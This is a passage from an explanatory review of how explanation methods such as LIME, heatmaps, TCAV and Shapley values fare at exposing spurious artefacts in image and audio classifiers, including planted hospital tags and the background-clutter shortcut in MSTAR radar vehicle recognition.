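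For the horse score of 1 × shape + 3 × tag, LIME's copies of a tagged photograph score 4 (both visible), 1 (tag hidden), 3 (shape hidden) and 0 (both hidden), and fitting these scores gives weights of 1 for the shape and 3 for the tag. An untagged photograph has no tag to grey out, so LIME, like integrated gradients, misses the reliance on the tag there. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a list of patches also can't explain a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the tone it relies on runs through every patch.

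The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of which were correct. The two mistakes were a husky in snow, which the classifier called a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it called a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered the same questions again after seeing LIME's explanations for the same photographs. The number who trusted it fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned the snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

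These students had an easier task than a developer checking a new network. Both mistakes pointed to the snow, and nearly half of the students had named it before they saw any explanation. The snow was also large, easy to see and present in many of the photographs. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so the second look may account for some of the gain. Because no student saw a reliable classifier, one who distrusted every classifier would have counted as a success.

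Another experiment in the same paper is more convincing on this point. Its classifiers sorted messages from two online discussion groups, one on atheism and one on Christianity. The first classifier reached 94.0% accuracy on held-out messages but only 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects, partly because it relied on header words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost always in the atheism group. The researchers removed many such words before training a second classifier, which reached 88.6% on held-out messages and 69.0% on the web pages. People with no training in machine learning saw explanations of both classifiers side by side. They were good at picking the one that would do better in the real world, even though the other was more accurate on held-out messages. Other participants then marked words for deletion from the worse classifier. After three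 rounds of retraining, each taking under four minutes, it did much better on the web pages.

So people can find artefacts that nobody has described to them, at least when the artefacts are readable words and the explanation lists them. But the participants who compared the bad classifier with a cleaner one had a point of comparison that developers usually lack.

### A hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background

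Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, set out to test explanations on people who do not know what is wrong. Their training images included 12,282 hand X-rays in five classes of bone age, 5,778 knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted one of three artefacts in one class of each collection: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added the tag to the images of children before puberty.

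They measured how much each network relied on its artefact with a *spurious score*. They took artefact-free images that the network did not assign to the affected class, added the artefact, and counted how many moved into that class. If a network assigns 100 untagged hands to other ages, and 90 of them change to "pre-puberty" when a tag is added, the score is 0.90. This repeats the test with the tag on the car photograph over a collection of images. Networks that scored above 0.85 were classed as defective, and those that scored below 0.1 for every artefact and class were classed as sound. Networks that rely moderately on an artefact belong to neither group, so the study compares only extreme cases, which should be the easiest to tell apart.

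The study uses three measures of how similar two heatmaps look. The *known-artefact measure* compares a defective network's heatmap of a tagged image with an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag, so a high value is good. The *unknown-artefact measure* compares the heatmaps that a defective and a sound network give for the same untagged image. A high value is bad, because a developer who has only untagged images would see nothing unusual. The *false-alarm measure* compares the two networks' heatmaps of the same tagged image. A high value is also bad here, because the sound network then looks as defective as the other one. A variant of this measure compares the sound network's heatmap with the ideal tag-only heatmap.

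Similarity here is the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. Adebayo and colleagues count 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the tag in the hand X-rays:

| Heatmap method | Known artefact | Unknown artefact | False alarm | Sound network against tag-only heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
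| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of 50 noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network.

The heatmaps mark the tag when a defective network is given an image containing one. The last column shows that they also mark it, though somewhat less, for networks that do not rely on it. With the plain gradient, the values are 0.65 for the defective networks and 0.56 for the sound ones. In the dog photographs the order is reversed, with 0.71 for the defective networks and 0.76 for the sound ones. This fits Clark and colleagues' finding that a conspicuous mark attracts attribution whatever the network has learned.

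### What the unknown-artefact measure can support

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the unknown-artefact measure that a developer cannot discover the tag from heatmaps of untagged images, but their figures don't support this very well. On their own scale, values of 0.35 to 0.39 count as weak similarity, so with three of the four methods the defective and sound networks gave rather different heatmaps for the same untagged hand. Only guided backpropagation produced heatmaps that looked much alike.

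That does not show that the heatmaps would have warned anybody either. Two sound networks with different random seeds may also give different heatmaps. The researchers trained five networks of each kind, but the published tables have no figure for such a pair. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether 0.37 reflects the tag or only the seed. A developer also normally has only one network, and so has no second heatmap to compare.

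The results for blur show how little a low value proves. For the hand X-rays, the known-artefact measure was only 0.13 to 0.21, so the heatmaps hardly marked the blurred background even when it was there. Yet the unknown-artefact measure was 0.24 to 0.29 for three of the methods, lower than for the tag. If a low value meant that a developer could detect the artefact, blur would be easier to detect in images that lack it than in images that have it. (The blur figures themselves need some caution, because another table in the appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison with the ideal heatmap.)

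Blur is difficult to identify from a heatmap because, like a sepia tone, it is a property of a large region. A heatmap that highlights the background does not show whether the network responds to the blur or to something else there.

### Testing a named concept

Concept tests avoid some of these problems. The usual one is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017). It finds a direction in the network's activations that separates a concept's examples from random images, then shifts the activations of every image of a class slightly in that direction. The TCAV score is the share of those images for which the shift raises the class score. If it does so for 90 zebra photographs out of 100, the score of "striped" for zebras is 0.9. Even a random set of pictures yields a direction, so Kim and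 colleagues repeat the procedure with different random images, typically 500 times, and keep only concepts whose scores differ consistently from 0.5.

Each unit step towards "tag" raises the horse score by 3, whether or not the photograph has a tag. TCAV can therefore detect reliance on the tag in untagged photographs, which integrated gradients and LIME cannot. It needs pictures of tags, though 30 from a search engine were sometimes enough for Kim and colleagues. The TCAV score also does not measure the size of the effect. A unit step towards "shape" raises the horse score by only 1, but steps towards either concept raise it for every photograph, so both concepts get a TCAV score of 1.

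Kim and colleagues compared TCAV with heatmaps on photographs of zebras, taxis and cucumbers that carried a written caption. They trained four networks, varying how often the caption matched the picture, and then measured accuracy on photographs without captions to find out what each network relied on. For taxis, the networks relied more on the picture than the caption even when the caption had always been right in training, which shows that a network may not rely mainly on an artefact even when it predicts the class perfectly. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty people rated the importance of picture and caption from heatmaps instead, and they identified the more important one only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. They had been told which artefact to consider, so a lack of suspicion can't explain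 their failure.

Adebayo and colleagues tried TCAV on the hand X-rays, using the parts of the hand and wrist that a radiologist would inspect as the concepts. When they added the tag as a concept, TCAV distinguished the network that relied on it. When they tested only the anatomical concepts, they found no statistically significant difference between defective and sound networks. TCAV did not detect the blur even when they included blur as a concept.

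A method called ACE has a program propose the concepts by cutting images into segments and treating the segments as candidates. When Adebayo's group tested it, the cutting step isolated the tag in only a quarter of the images and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

The measures compare images with images, so Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge networks that classify dog breeds. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. One group heard beforehand that the network might rely on an artefact, and the other did not. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training images or only the network's predictions, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the network for use. Influential training images are those whose removal from the training set would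 most change the network's error on the image in question. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Defective network, no warning | Defective network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no explanation method led participants to reject the defective network conclusively. Among participants who were warned, only those who saw TCAV scores rejected it, with a median response of 2.

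The paper concludes that no method was effective for uninformed participants, but the results in its table are slightly better than that. Without a warning, people rated the defective network 4 when they saw no explanation and 3 when they saw any of the three types of explanation. The paper reports all three reductions as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, people also rated the sound network higher than the defective one. The explanations seem to have made people hesitate. Influential images had the same effect on ratings of the sound network, so with that method the hesitation had little to do with the defect.

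Medians on a five-point scale are coarse. Participants who had a warning but no explanation rated the defective network above the sound one, 4 to 3. That makes no sense as a judgement, and it suggests that a median can differ by a point for reasons other than the network's quality. A rating of 3 also gives a developer no reason to hold a network back. A developer who does hesitate still has to find out what is wrong, and TCAV was most useful to people who already knew what might be wrong.

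Influential images can even make a defective network look sound. One way to judge them is by the share that belong to the same class as the image in question. This share rose in the defective networks, because the influential images for a tagged hand tend to be other tagged hands, which all belong to the right class.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations may contain evidence of an unknown artefact even if people do not notice it. They replaced the human judge with a second classifier, which predicts from an explanation whether it came from a defective or a sound network. The classifier's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, which is 0.5 if it does no better than guessing and 1 if it is always right.

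For each artefact, they trained 100 defective and 100 sound networks from different starting weights. They trained the classifier on the explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. This supplies the baseline the earlier study lacked. Differences in starting weights cannot help the classifier with networks it was not trained on, so it can beat 0.5 only if defective networks differ consistently from sound ones.

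The images were simple computer-drawn shapes from two collections, dSprites and 3dshapes, and the artefacts were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. Heatmaps from integrated gradients scored 0.72 to 0.83 on dSprites and 0.99 to 1.00 on 3dshapes. Across the two collections, influential training images scored 0.68 to 0.89 and a concept method scored 0.57 to 0.74.

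The most surprising scores come from heatmaps of images that had no artefact and belonged to a class the artefact had never marked. On 3dshapes, the classifier still identified the defective networks from these heatmaps at least 98% of the time, although Cardozo and colleagues could find nothing in them that a person might use. For comparison, they drew ideal heatmaps that mark the stripe, or the place where it would be, whenever it matters. On dSprites images of the same kind, the ideal heatmaps scored 0.49, no better than guessing, while the real ones scored 0.69 with the same artefact. So the classifier used some difference other than a bright patch where the artefact belongs. It may have picked up a general side effect of training on altered images.

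The same artificial heatmaps cast doubt on the similarity index. Heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-artefact measure, against 1.000 for the ideal ones, whereas Adebayo and colleagues had found values close to zero for unrelated images. The index evidently depends heavily on the kind of image, so a scale of weak, moderate and high similarity based on one image collection may be of little use for another.

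Cardozo and colleagues have good evidence that explanations contain information about whether a network relies on an artefact, but a developer can't use their method to find an unknown one. The method needs 100 networks that rely on the artefact, and to train them somebody must already know the artefact and plant it. A developer who knows the artefact can simply paste it into a few images and check the network's answers. The method would become useful if a classifier trained on squares and stripes could also recognise a network that relies on, say, a hospital tag. Their scores don't show whether it could, because they trained a separate classifier for each artefact.

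### Uneven heatmaps of a planted artefact

Heatmaps can also differ between training runs even when every network has found the same artefact. In *Identifying preflare spectral features using explainable artificial intelligence*, Panos, Kleint and Zbinden (2023) wanted to know which parts of the Sun's ultraviolet spectrum signal a coming flare. They first tested heatmaps on a problem with a known answer. They copied 700,000 spectra from a NASA satellite and added a small disturbance to the middle of each copy. The network had to distinguish the copies from the originals, which differed only in that disturbance.

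They used Grad-CAM, which takes the patterns that a network's last convolutional layer has detected, weights each by its effect on the score, and stretches the result over the input. In one run, the heatmap settled on the disturbance as accuracy rose to 100%. But when they trained the network again, two runs with nearly perfect accuracy gave heatmaps that covered the disturbance lopsidedly and also gave some weight to the two strongest lines of the spectrum, which were the same in both classes.

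Panos and colleagues suggest that a network stops improving once it has found part of the disturbance, because its answers are already right, so they averaged the heatmaps of many networks. The average covered the disturbance evenly, though some weight remained on the two lines.

An average of this kind is a good guide to what distinguishes the classes in the data, which is what a solar physicist wants to know, but it is less suitable for checking one network before use. If that network relies on the left half of an artefact, a lopsided heatmap is correct, and the even average describes the group of networks rather than the one that will be used. The unevenness may also come partly from Grad-CAM, since this network reduces 240 wavelengths to 22 positions, which Grad-CAM then stretches back to full length. The network might also really rely on the two lines, if it compared them with the middle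 of the spectrum to detect the disturbance there. Somebody who did not know about the disturbance would see three marked regions and could not tell from the heatmap which one to worry about.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent detection tests have succeeded most clearly when the artefact is present in the input that people inspect. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to recordings of emotional speech. For a network trained on these recordings, the best explanation method located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance. The paper claims that such explanations would expose the problem to a developer who did not know about it. That seems plausible for audible coughs, but the AUC measures how well the explanations match the coughs' known positions, not what a listener would conclude from them. A network trained on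 the original recordings also gave coughs some weight, as one would expect if its score reacts to unfamiliar noises.

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) comes closer to the case of a developer who has no particular artefact in mind. The paper's program collects the moments that matter for classification in many recordings and groups the sounds that recur, and a person then listens to the groups. This revealed classifiers that relied on laughter to recognise applause. The method resembles spectral relevance analysis, but it groups sounds by what they are, so the artefact need not occur at the same place each time.

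An artefact is still hard to detect when it is missing from the image being explained. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to tell sheep from cows on photographs with a planted patch, and then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM could not mark the missing patch and mainly highlighted the sheep. To address this, the paper traces the prediction back to regions of the training images, where the patch does appear.

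Another approach is to have a program generate images that activate a class. *DEXTER* (2025) does this, and in one network, none of the five most important features for the class "dog sled" included a sled. Whether that is a defect depends on who judges it. Kim and colleagues had found that the concept "Siberian husky" mattered for dog sleds, and they listed this among the results that agreed with common sense.

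User studies from these years do not settle whether an uninformed person would reject a defective network. The 100 participants in the *DEXTER* study judged how well explanations matched what the classifier attended to. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants mark concepts that a network should not use, but the instructions first tell them about wolves and snow, so they resemble Adebayo's informed group. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that people predicted a classifier's decisions less accurately after seeing uninformative explanations than people who saw none. A heatmap that marks whatever is conspicuous could therefore be worse than no heatmap for someone who has no other clue.

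For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) looks for suspect attributes in the training data rather than in a heatmap. It first searches for attributes that correlate with a label, then tests which of them the classifier relies on, since a classifier may use only some. This would work for the hospital tag if somebody had recorded which X-rays carry one, or if a program could recognise tags, but it would miss an attribute that nobody has thought to record, such as a slight blur.

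## Radar images of vehicles recognised from the ground around them

A neural network can often identify the vehicles in MSTAR, the standard collection of radar images for vehicle recognition, from the ground around them. This artefact is unintentional and covers most of every image. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) calls it a common pitfall of the collection, and researchers have published warnings about it since 2004, so nobody needs a heatmap to discover it. It is less clear how much a given network depends on the ground and how much harm that does, and different tests have given very different numbers.

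### Target, shadow and clutter

Synthetic aperture radar sends out radio pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes it receives along the way into one image. Spots that return a strong echo appear bright. The radar works at night and in any weather, so it is useful for identifying vehicles from a distance. But the images are grainy and distorted, and an untrained person can't tell one vehicle from another in them, as Belloni, Aouf and colleagues point out in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*. This also makes explanations harder to judge, because few people could say whether a speckled patch beside a tank should affect the answer, whereas anyone can see that a copyright tag has nothing to do with horses.

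Two US military research agencies, DARPA and AFRL, produced the MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) dataset in the 1990s. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the studies in the field still rely on it. The usual version has ten vehicles, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. In the standard test, researchers train networks on images taken with the radar pointing 17° below the horizontal and test them on images taken at 15°. The copy used in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), a single-author preprint, has 3,671 training images, about 370 per vehicle, and 3,203 test images. The vehicles stand on flat grassland, and the ground is similar in the training and test images.

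Researchers divide each image into three regions. The *target* is the vehicle, usually a bright patch in the centre. The *shadow* is the dark area behind it that the pulses do not reach. Its length and outline depend on the vehicle's height and shape, so the shadow is at least partly a feature the network is meant to use. *Clutter* is the echo from everything else, which in MSTAR is mostly grass. It should be almost unrelated to the type of vehicle, although some pulses bounce between the vehicle and the ground before they return, and these can leave traces of the vehicle's structure in the clutter.

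### Blacking out regions for a trained network

Belloni's group trained a network on whole MSTAR images and then blacked out regions of the test images, which is test-time removal. The network classified these shares of the images correctly:

| Visible regions | Correct |
|---|---|
| All three | 98% |
| Target and clutter | 65% |
| Target and shadow | 33% |
| Clutter and shadow | 27% |
| Target only | 34% |
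| Clutter only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

Hiding the clutter reduced the network's performance nearly as much as hiding the vehicle. But clutter fills most of the image, so much of that drop may come from the unfamiliar black area, as in Hooker and colleagues' experiment with ImageNet. The result therefore doesn't show that the network relied on the two almost equally.

With only the clutter visible, the network recognised 97% of the images of the ZIL truck. Belloni and colleagues suggest that it may choose the ZIL whenever it is uncertain, which would make it right about every ZIL image, whatever the image showed. The average of 23% for clutter comes mainly from this truck and the BTR70, a personnel carrier recognised in 70% of its images. The network recognised no more than 37% of the images of any other vehicle.

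Replacing the grass with other grass would be a fairer test than replacing it with black. Shaya cites an experiment by Geng and colleagues in which accuracy fell to 50–60% when they swapped the background clutter in the test images. This is better evidence that the network relied on the background, because the images still showed a vehicle on plausible ground. However, traces of the cutting and pasting could account for some of the fall.

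*Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) used heatmaps and reports the opposite, that a network trained on MSTAR relied only on the target and not on the clutter. This may be true of that network, since networks differ. But the vehicle is the brightest thing in most of these images, and Clark and colleagues found that heatmaps tend to mark conspicuous features whatever a network has learned. A heatmap centred on the vehicle is therefore weak evidence that the surrounding ground has no effect.

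### Dividing the score among three regions

Hiding one region at a time can't deal well with regions that work together. If a network needs both the target and the clutter, hiding either one destroys most of the score, and each seems to deserve nearly all the credit. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, used Shapley values instead. Lloyd Shapley devised these in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the three regions, and the proceeds are the network's score for the correct vehicle. The value for region i is

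φᵢ = Σ_A [ |A|! × (n − |A| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A) ]

The sum runs over every set A of regions that does not contain i, including the empty set. |A| is the number of regions in A, n is the total number of regions, and v(A) is the score when only the regions in A are visible. The last bracket is how much the score changes when region i becomes visible too. The fraction is the probability that exactly the regions in A come before i in a random ordering of all the regions.

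The following scores are invented to show the calculation:

| Visible regions | Score (invented) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Target | 3 |
| Clutter | 3 |
| Shadow | 0 |
| Target and clutter | 8 |
| Target and shadow | 5 |
| Clutter and shadow | 3 |
| All three | 10 |

Three regions can be revealed in six orders. The clutter comes first in two of them and adds 3 each time. In one order it follows the target alone and adds 8 − 3 = 5, and in another it follows the shadow alone and adds 3 − 0 = 3. In the remaining two it comes last and adds 10 − 5 = 5 each time. The average is (3 + 3 + 5 + 3 + 5 + 5) / 6 = 4. The same calculation gives 5 for the target and 1 for the shadow. The three values add up to the full score of 10, so the clutter's share is 40%.

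The clutter's 40% share includes credit for points that also depend on the target, so it does not mean that the network would get 40% of its answers right from the grass alone. The target and the clutter score 3 each alone but 8 together, and the Shapley value splits the extra 2 points equally between them. One of the clutter's 4 points therefore depends on the vehicle also being visible. Similarly, the shadow scores nothing alone but adds 2 points once the target is visible, and it gets half of those.

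### What to put in place of a hidden region

A trained network needs a complete image, so researchers must choose what to put in the hidden regions. Li's group filled them with fixed replacement values, a variant that Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call Baseline Shapley in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies certain fairness conditions, but Sundararajan and Najmi show that there are many ways to apply it to a network, with very different results.

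Black is an especially poor baseline for radar images. A radar shadow is already almost black, so it would get almost no credit, even if filling it with grass would change the network's answer. Integrated gradients with a black baseline misses a dark border for the same reason. Belloni's group used black, and they acknowledge that this may be why hiding the shadow did the least damage in their test. Li and colleagues filled hidden regions with random noise that looks different from all three regions, which allows the shadow to get credit. But the noise has its own brightness, and the brightness of the ground is one of the suspected artefacts, so a different noise level could give different shares.

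Training a separate network for every combination of regions would also avoid the need for a baseline. *BSED* (2023) says that the definition of v(A) strictly requires this, but that it takes far too long. Training them all would be feasible with three regions, but like any method that retrains after removing part of the input, it would measure the information in the regions rather than one network's reliance on them.

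### Shares of the clutter in eight networks

Li's group computed the shares for eight networks, averaging over five repetitions. Four of them are in this table, together with the results of a second experiment in which they equalised the brightness of the ground:

| Network | Clutter | Target | Shadow | Test accuracy | Clutter, equalised | Test accuracy, equalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 36% | 45% | 20% | 95.7% | 7% | 90.3% |
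| AM-CNN | 27% | 53% | 20% | 97.2% | 11% | 90.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 38% | 36% | 26% | 98.0% | 36% | 93.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 50% | 27% | 23% | 98.2% | 45% | 95.2% |

A-ConvNet is a small network designed for radar images, and ConvNeXt-Tiny is a much larger one designed for photographs. ConvNeXt-Tiny had both the highest test accuracy of the eight networks and the largest share for clutter. A developer who chose by test accuracy would therefore have picked the network whose score depended most on the grass, at least by this measure.

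In A-ConvNet, the target had a negative value for some vehicles, meaning that on average the vehicle's own pixels lowered the score for the correct answer.

Without its earlier training on photographs, ConvNeXt-Tiny reached a test accuracy of only 55%, and Li and colleagues report that it also overfitted the clutter more. Lapuschkin and colleagues had suggested that earlier training may protect a network against artefacts in a small collection. It seems to have helped here, but the clutter still accounted for half of the score.

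These shares come from replacing regions of the image with noise at test time, so they describe what the trained networks do. However, the networks were not trained on images with regions full of noise, and the clutter may get a large share partly because replacing it changes so much of the image. The second experiment helps to check this.

### Equalising the brightness of the ground

Li's group suspected that the networks used the *signal-to-clutter ratio*, which compares the average brightness of the vehicle with that of the ground:

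ratio in decibels = 20 × log₁₀(mean target brightness / mean clutter brightness)

In the training images, this ratio ranges from 9.3 decibels for the BTR70 to 16.7 for the ZSU, an air-defence vehicle. So the BTR70 is on average about three times as bright as the ground around it, and the ZSU nearly seven times. The ratios are almost the same in the test images, and the ten vehicles rank in the same order. A network that learned this ratio could therefore rule out many wrong answers without using the vehicle's shape.

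To find out whether the ratio causes the reliance on clutter, they drew a new ratio at random between 11 and 14 decibels for each image, whatever the vehicle. They then multiplied every clutter pixel by

α = 10^((old ratio − new ratio) / 20)

When the ratio of a ZSU image is changed from 16.7 to 12, α is 10^(4.7/20), or about 1.7, so the ground becomes 70% brighter. The vehicle and the texture of the grass stay the same. Networks trained on these images can no longer use the ratio to tell the vehicles apart.

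The clutter's share in A-ConvNet fell from 36% to 7%. Li's group changed only the brightness of the ground, so this is good evidence that brightness was the main reason A-ConvNet relied on the clutter. The size of the clutter region alone can't explain the original 36%, because the region was just as large in the second experiment, where replacing it with noise had little effect.

In ConvNeXt-Tiny, the share fell only from 50% to 45%. Li's group think that large networks can also memorise the texture of the grass, which the experiment left intact. This is plausible because vegetation of different height or wetness reflects pulses differently. But they did not test the explanation by removing the texture, and because the share stayed high, this network could simply be reacting strongly to noise.

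The ratio depends on the vehicle as well as the ground, because a vehicle that reflects strongly raises it. The software that converts MSTAR data into ordinary pictures rescales the brightness, and if it does so separately for each image, a very bright vehicle makes the grass around it darker in the picture. In that case, some of what the networks learned from the clutter may have come indirectly from the vehicle. It would still be an artefact, since the same vehicle would have a different ratio on gravel or wet soil.

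Test accuracy fell in all eight networks after the change, in one case from 92.8% to 77.6%, so a developer who judged the correction by the standard test would have rejected it. The drop doesn't mean that the networks became worse at recognising vehicles, because the original test images still had the old association between brightness and vehicle, which the new networks had not learned, and the ground in them now differed from the ground in the training images.

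### Training without the vehicle

Shaya used retrained removal instead. For each kind of input, he trained three new ConvNeXt-Small networks, which had already learned from photographs, and tested them on images with the same kind of mask. In the *background-only* test, a black square covers the vehicle. In the *target-only* test, everything outside the square is black. He ran these tests on MSTAR and on ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection that Liu's group built to replace it. ATRNet-STAR shows 40 types of civilian vehicle, which a drone photographed by radar in a city, at a factory, in woodland, on sandstone and on bare soil. These are the average accuracies:

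| Input | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, random split | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Target only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Position of the mask only | – | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Chance | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, the black square was 96 pixels wide in images 128 pixels wide, which left only a 16-pixel frame around the edge. The 73.3% accuracy shows that this frame contains a lot of information about which vehicle stood in the middle, but not that the network that scored 99.1% used any of it. The target-only networks scored 98.5%, so a network trained on whole images could have reached almost the same accuracy using only the middle of the image.

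Some of the information in the frame might come from shadows. A vehicle 3 metres high casts a shadow about 11 metres long when the radar looks down at 15°, and Shaya did not separately test for shadow that extends beyond the square. But widening the square from 64 to 96 pixels, which hides much more of any shadow, only reduced accuracy from 74.9% to 73.3%. A small network without earlier training still got 39.9% right from a frame 8 pixels wide. So most of the information probably comes from the grass. Shaya also adjusted the contrast of each masked image using only its visible pixels, so the brightness of a hidden vehicle could not affect the brightness of the frame.

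Removing a vehicle's surroundings only at test time can give a very different result from removing them in training too. Belloni's network recognised 34% of the vehicles when it saw only the target, while Shaya's target-only networks recognised 98.5%. The networks and masks differ, and Shaya's square lets in some ground and shadow, but the main difference is probably that only Shaya's networks had trained with black surroundings. Shaya's result shows that the vehicle and its immediate surroundings are enough to solve the task, even though Belloni's conventionally trained network could not solve it from the vehicle alone, for whatever reason.

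### Why a larger collection has the same artefact

Liu and colleagues criticise MSTAR for a "pseudo-correlation" between vehicles and background. Their own collection has several kinds of ground, but the background-only networks still reached 63.3% accuracy on it, 25 times chance.

Vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are not always in the centre of the image, so the mask moves with them, and its position might help a network identify the vehicle. To test this, Shaya trained networks on the mask's position alone, without the radar image. They classified 5.2% correctly, twice the chance level, so the position contains some information about the vehicle, but far too little to explain the 63.3% accuracy. The mask is always a square of the same size, so it can't show how large the vehicle is.

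Liu's group put a random 70% of the images into the training set and the rest into the test set, which probably explains much of the result. Each view yields four images of the same vehicle on the same patch of ground, one for each polarisation (the combination of directions in which the radio waves vibrate when the radar sends and receives them). The collection's 15,360 sandstone images match this exactly, as 40 vehicles, 2 radar bands, 4 depression angles, 12 directions and 4 polarisations multiply to that number. Shaya's experiments used 28,800 of the 97,375 images for training, so a test image had about a 65% chance that at least one of the other three images of the same view was in the training set. With the full training set, the chance would be about 97%.

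Liu's group also say that they did not move the vehicles often, because of the time and cost, so even images from other directions could show the same spot. A background-only network can therefore learn to identify a vehicle by recognising the place where it stood, without learning anything about the kind of ground on which trucks stand. The collection has many more images than MSTAR, but most of them repeat the same few pairings of vehicle and place.

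### Vehicles in new scenes

Liu's group also provide a harder test, in which networks train on images from sandstone and bare soil and must then recognise the vehicles in the city, at the factory and in woodland. Shaya's whole-image networks got 96.8% right on held-back images from the training scenes but 22.8% in the new scenes, where the target-only networks got 30.8% right.

This gain of 8 points is more informative about the whole-image networks than the 63.3% is. If those networks had ignored the ground, they should not have done worse than networks without access to it. They did worse, so the ground must have affected their answers and, on balance, caused more errors. The gain appeared in all three new scenes, although it was only about 4 points in woodland. The standard deviation over three seeds was 0.8 points for both figures, so chance differences between training runs are unlikely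 to explain the gain.

The figures don't show how the ground made the whole-image networks less accurate in the new scenes. The networks may have learned to associate particular patches of ground with particular vehicles, which is the artefact, and those associations no longer held. Or buildings and trees may have disrupted networks that had never been trained on images containing any. The accuracy of the background-only networks fell from 75.6% in the training scenes to 6.9% in the new ones, barely above the 5.2% for the position of the mask. What they had learned about the ground was therefore nearly useless in the new scenes, but this doesn't show how much of it the whole-image networks had learned.

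The ground is only part of the problem. The accuracy of the target-only networks also fell, from 94.7% to 30.8%. Buildings can put a vehicle in shadow, and the echoes of nearby trees can overlap with its own, so the vehicle itself looks different in the new scenes. The target-only images also still contain some ground, because their square is 80 pixels wide and the median box around a vehicle, at 45 by 45 pixels, fills only about a third of it. A tighter mask might raise accuracy further, or lower it by cutting off useful shadow.

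### Attempts to correct the networks

Hiding the ground is a simple correction that should be possible in practice. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) describes recognition as two steps, finding likely vehicles in a large image and then classifying them, so a system would already have a rough location for the mask. But a system that misclassifies 69% of vehicles in new scenes is still not much use. The best result Liu's group report for this test is 33.6%, from HDANet, a network that takes whole images as input but is also trained to identify which pixels belong to the vehicle. The ordinary ConvNeXt reached 16.5% in their experiments.

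Another hope was that earlier training on radar images would teach a network to attend to vehicles. *SARATR-X* (2024) presents a foundation model, a network trained on a large general collection so that others can adapt it to their own tasks. It learned first from photographs and then from about 180,000 radar images, by filling in parts that the training program had hidden. Shaya adapted it to both collections and compared it with ConvNeXt:

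| Test | SARATR-X | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, whole image | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| MSTAR, background only | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR random split, whole image | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| ATRNet-STAR random split, background only | 67.5% | 63.3% |
| New scenes, whole image | 16.8% | 22.8% |
| New scenes, target only | 26.1% | 30.8% |

Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies on the background more than ConvNeXt does. The background-only figures don't establish this, because they come from networks trained on the background alone. They show that SARATR-X is better than ConvNeXt at extracting information from the ground when nothing else is available. Shaya suggests that SARATR-X may have learned a lot about terrain from being trained to fill in hidden parts of radar images, but he has not tested this.

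The new scenes allow a better comparison, because hiding the background there raised accuracy by similar amounts, 9.3 points for SARATR-X and 8.0 for ConvNeXt. The difference is small compared with the variation between seeds, so the ground seems to harm both networks about equally. Which network does better overall in new scenes also depends on the details of training, since Liu's group found SARATR-X ahead, at 19.5%. Earlier training on radar images did not solve the problem in either study.

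### An artefact in the view of the vehicle

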